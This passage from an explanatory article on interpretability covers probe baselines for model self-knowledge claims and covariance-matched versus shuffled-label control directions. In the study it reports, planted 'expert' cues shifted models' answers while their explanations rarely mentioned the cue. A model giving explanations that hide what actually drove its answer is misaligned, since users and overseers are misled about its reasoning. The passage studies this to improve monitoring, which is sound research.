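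Llama's prompt contained fewer examples than its activations have dimensions, so the examples couldn't fully determine an arbitrary direction. This could have made the test too hard, but when Singh and colleagues repeated it with enough examples on a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts, accuracy with permuted labels was still low.

They also trained linear probes to predict the principal-component labels from the model's input vectors, averaged over each sentence, before any layer had processed them. For the first principal component, these probes matched or exceeded the model's own accuracy, and results for other components were similar. The words in a sentence are therefore enough to predict its label.

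A similar check worked on a different test of self-knowledge, in which models predicted how strongly they would hold on to a fact that the prompt contradicted. The models' published accuracies were between 42% and 54%, while probes that received only the input vectors for the true and false answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", got between 48% and 57%.

Pimentel and colleagues' objection to probing applies here, since a powerful enough predictor could always get the labels from the text alone. But if a linear probe on the input vectors does as well as the model, the model's success is poor evidence that it is monitoring its activations. This doesn't show that the model uses the same shortcut, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of the test might show real access.

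### Random directions and shuffled labels

If reports depend on how much variance a direction explains, a good control direction should explain a typical amount. A covariance-matched random direction does this. To make one, the researcher computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations, draws a random vector from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scales it to length 1.

Suppose the activations have 100 independent dimensions, ten with a variance of 10 and ninety with a variance of 1. The total variance is 190, so an ordinary random direction captures 190/100 = 1.9 on average. A covariance-matched direction tends to point where the activations vary most, and captures about

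$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)} = \frac{1{,}090}{190} \approx 5.7 .$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This equals the total variance divided by the participation ratio, which is 33 in this example.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) compared this control with a shuffled one. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This cue made the three main models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the cue still affects the computation that produces the explanation.

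Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that distinguish which option the cue named, removed the activation's component along them, and measured how the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation changed. On this scale, 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue to name a different wrong option. The study repeated the removal with two control directions:

- a covariance-matched random direction, which tests whether removing any typical direction has the same effect
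- a direction from the same fitting procedure with the option labels shuffled, which tests whether the procedure has the same effect without knowing which option the cue named

In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions reconstructed the differences between cues with a held-out $R^2$ of 0.955. Removing them had an effect of 0.0028, small but clearly above zero. This was larger than the effect of removing a covariance-matched random direction in all three runs, even though the random control removed a component about 1.9 times as large. But removing the shuffled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and the component removed was about the same size as the real one. A study that used only the random control would have reported an effect specific to the cue.

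The shuffled direction probably does so well because it still comes from differences between activations under two cues. Shuffling hides which options the cues named but keeps anything those differences have in common. For example, the original cue always agrees with the model's answer and the replacement never does. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to pick up that change. The shuffle also alters which pairs of options the fit compares, so the 61% to 76% doesn't measure only the nonspecific part.

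Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests don't establish that the explanation uses the cue. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass both controls when the study replaced the component along the direction instead of removing it, but the real replacement changed the activation about three times as much as the shuffled control and about twelve times as much as the random one. Using directions of length 1 doesn't make the changes equal in size, so studies need to report the size of each change next to its effect.
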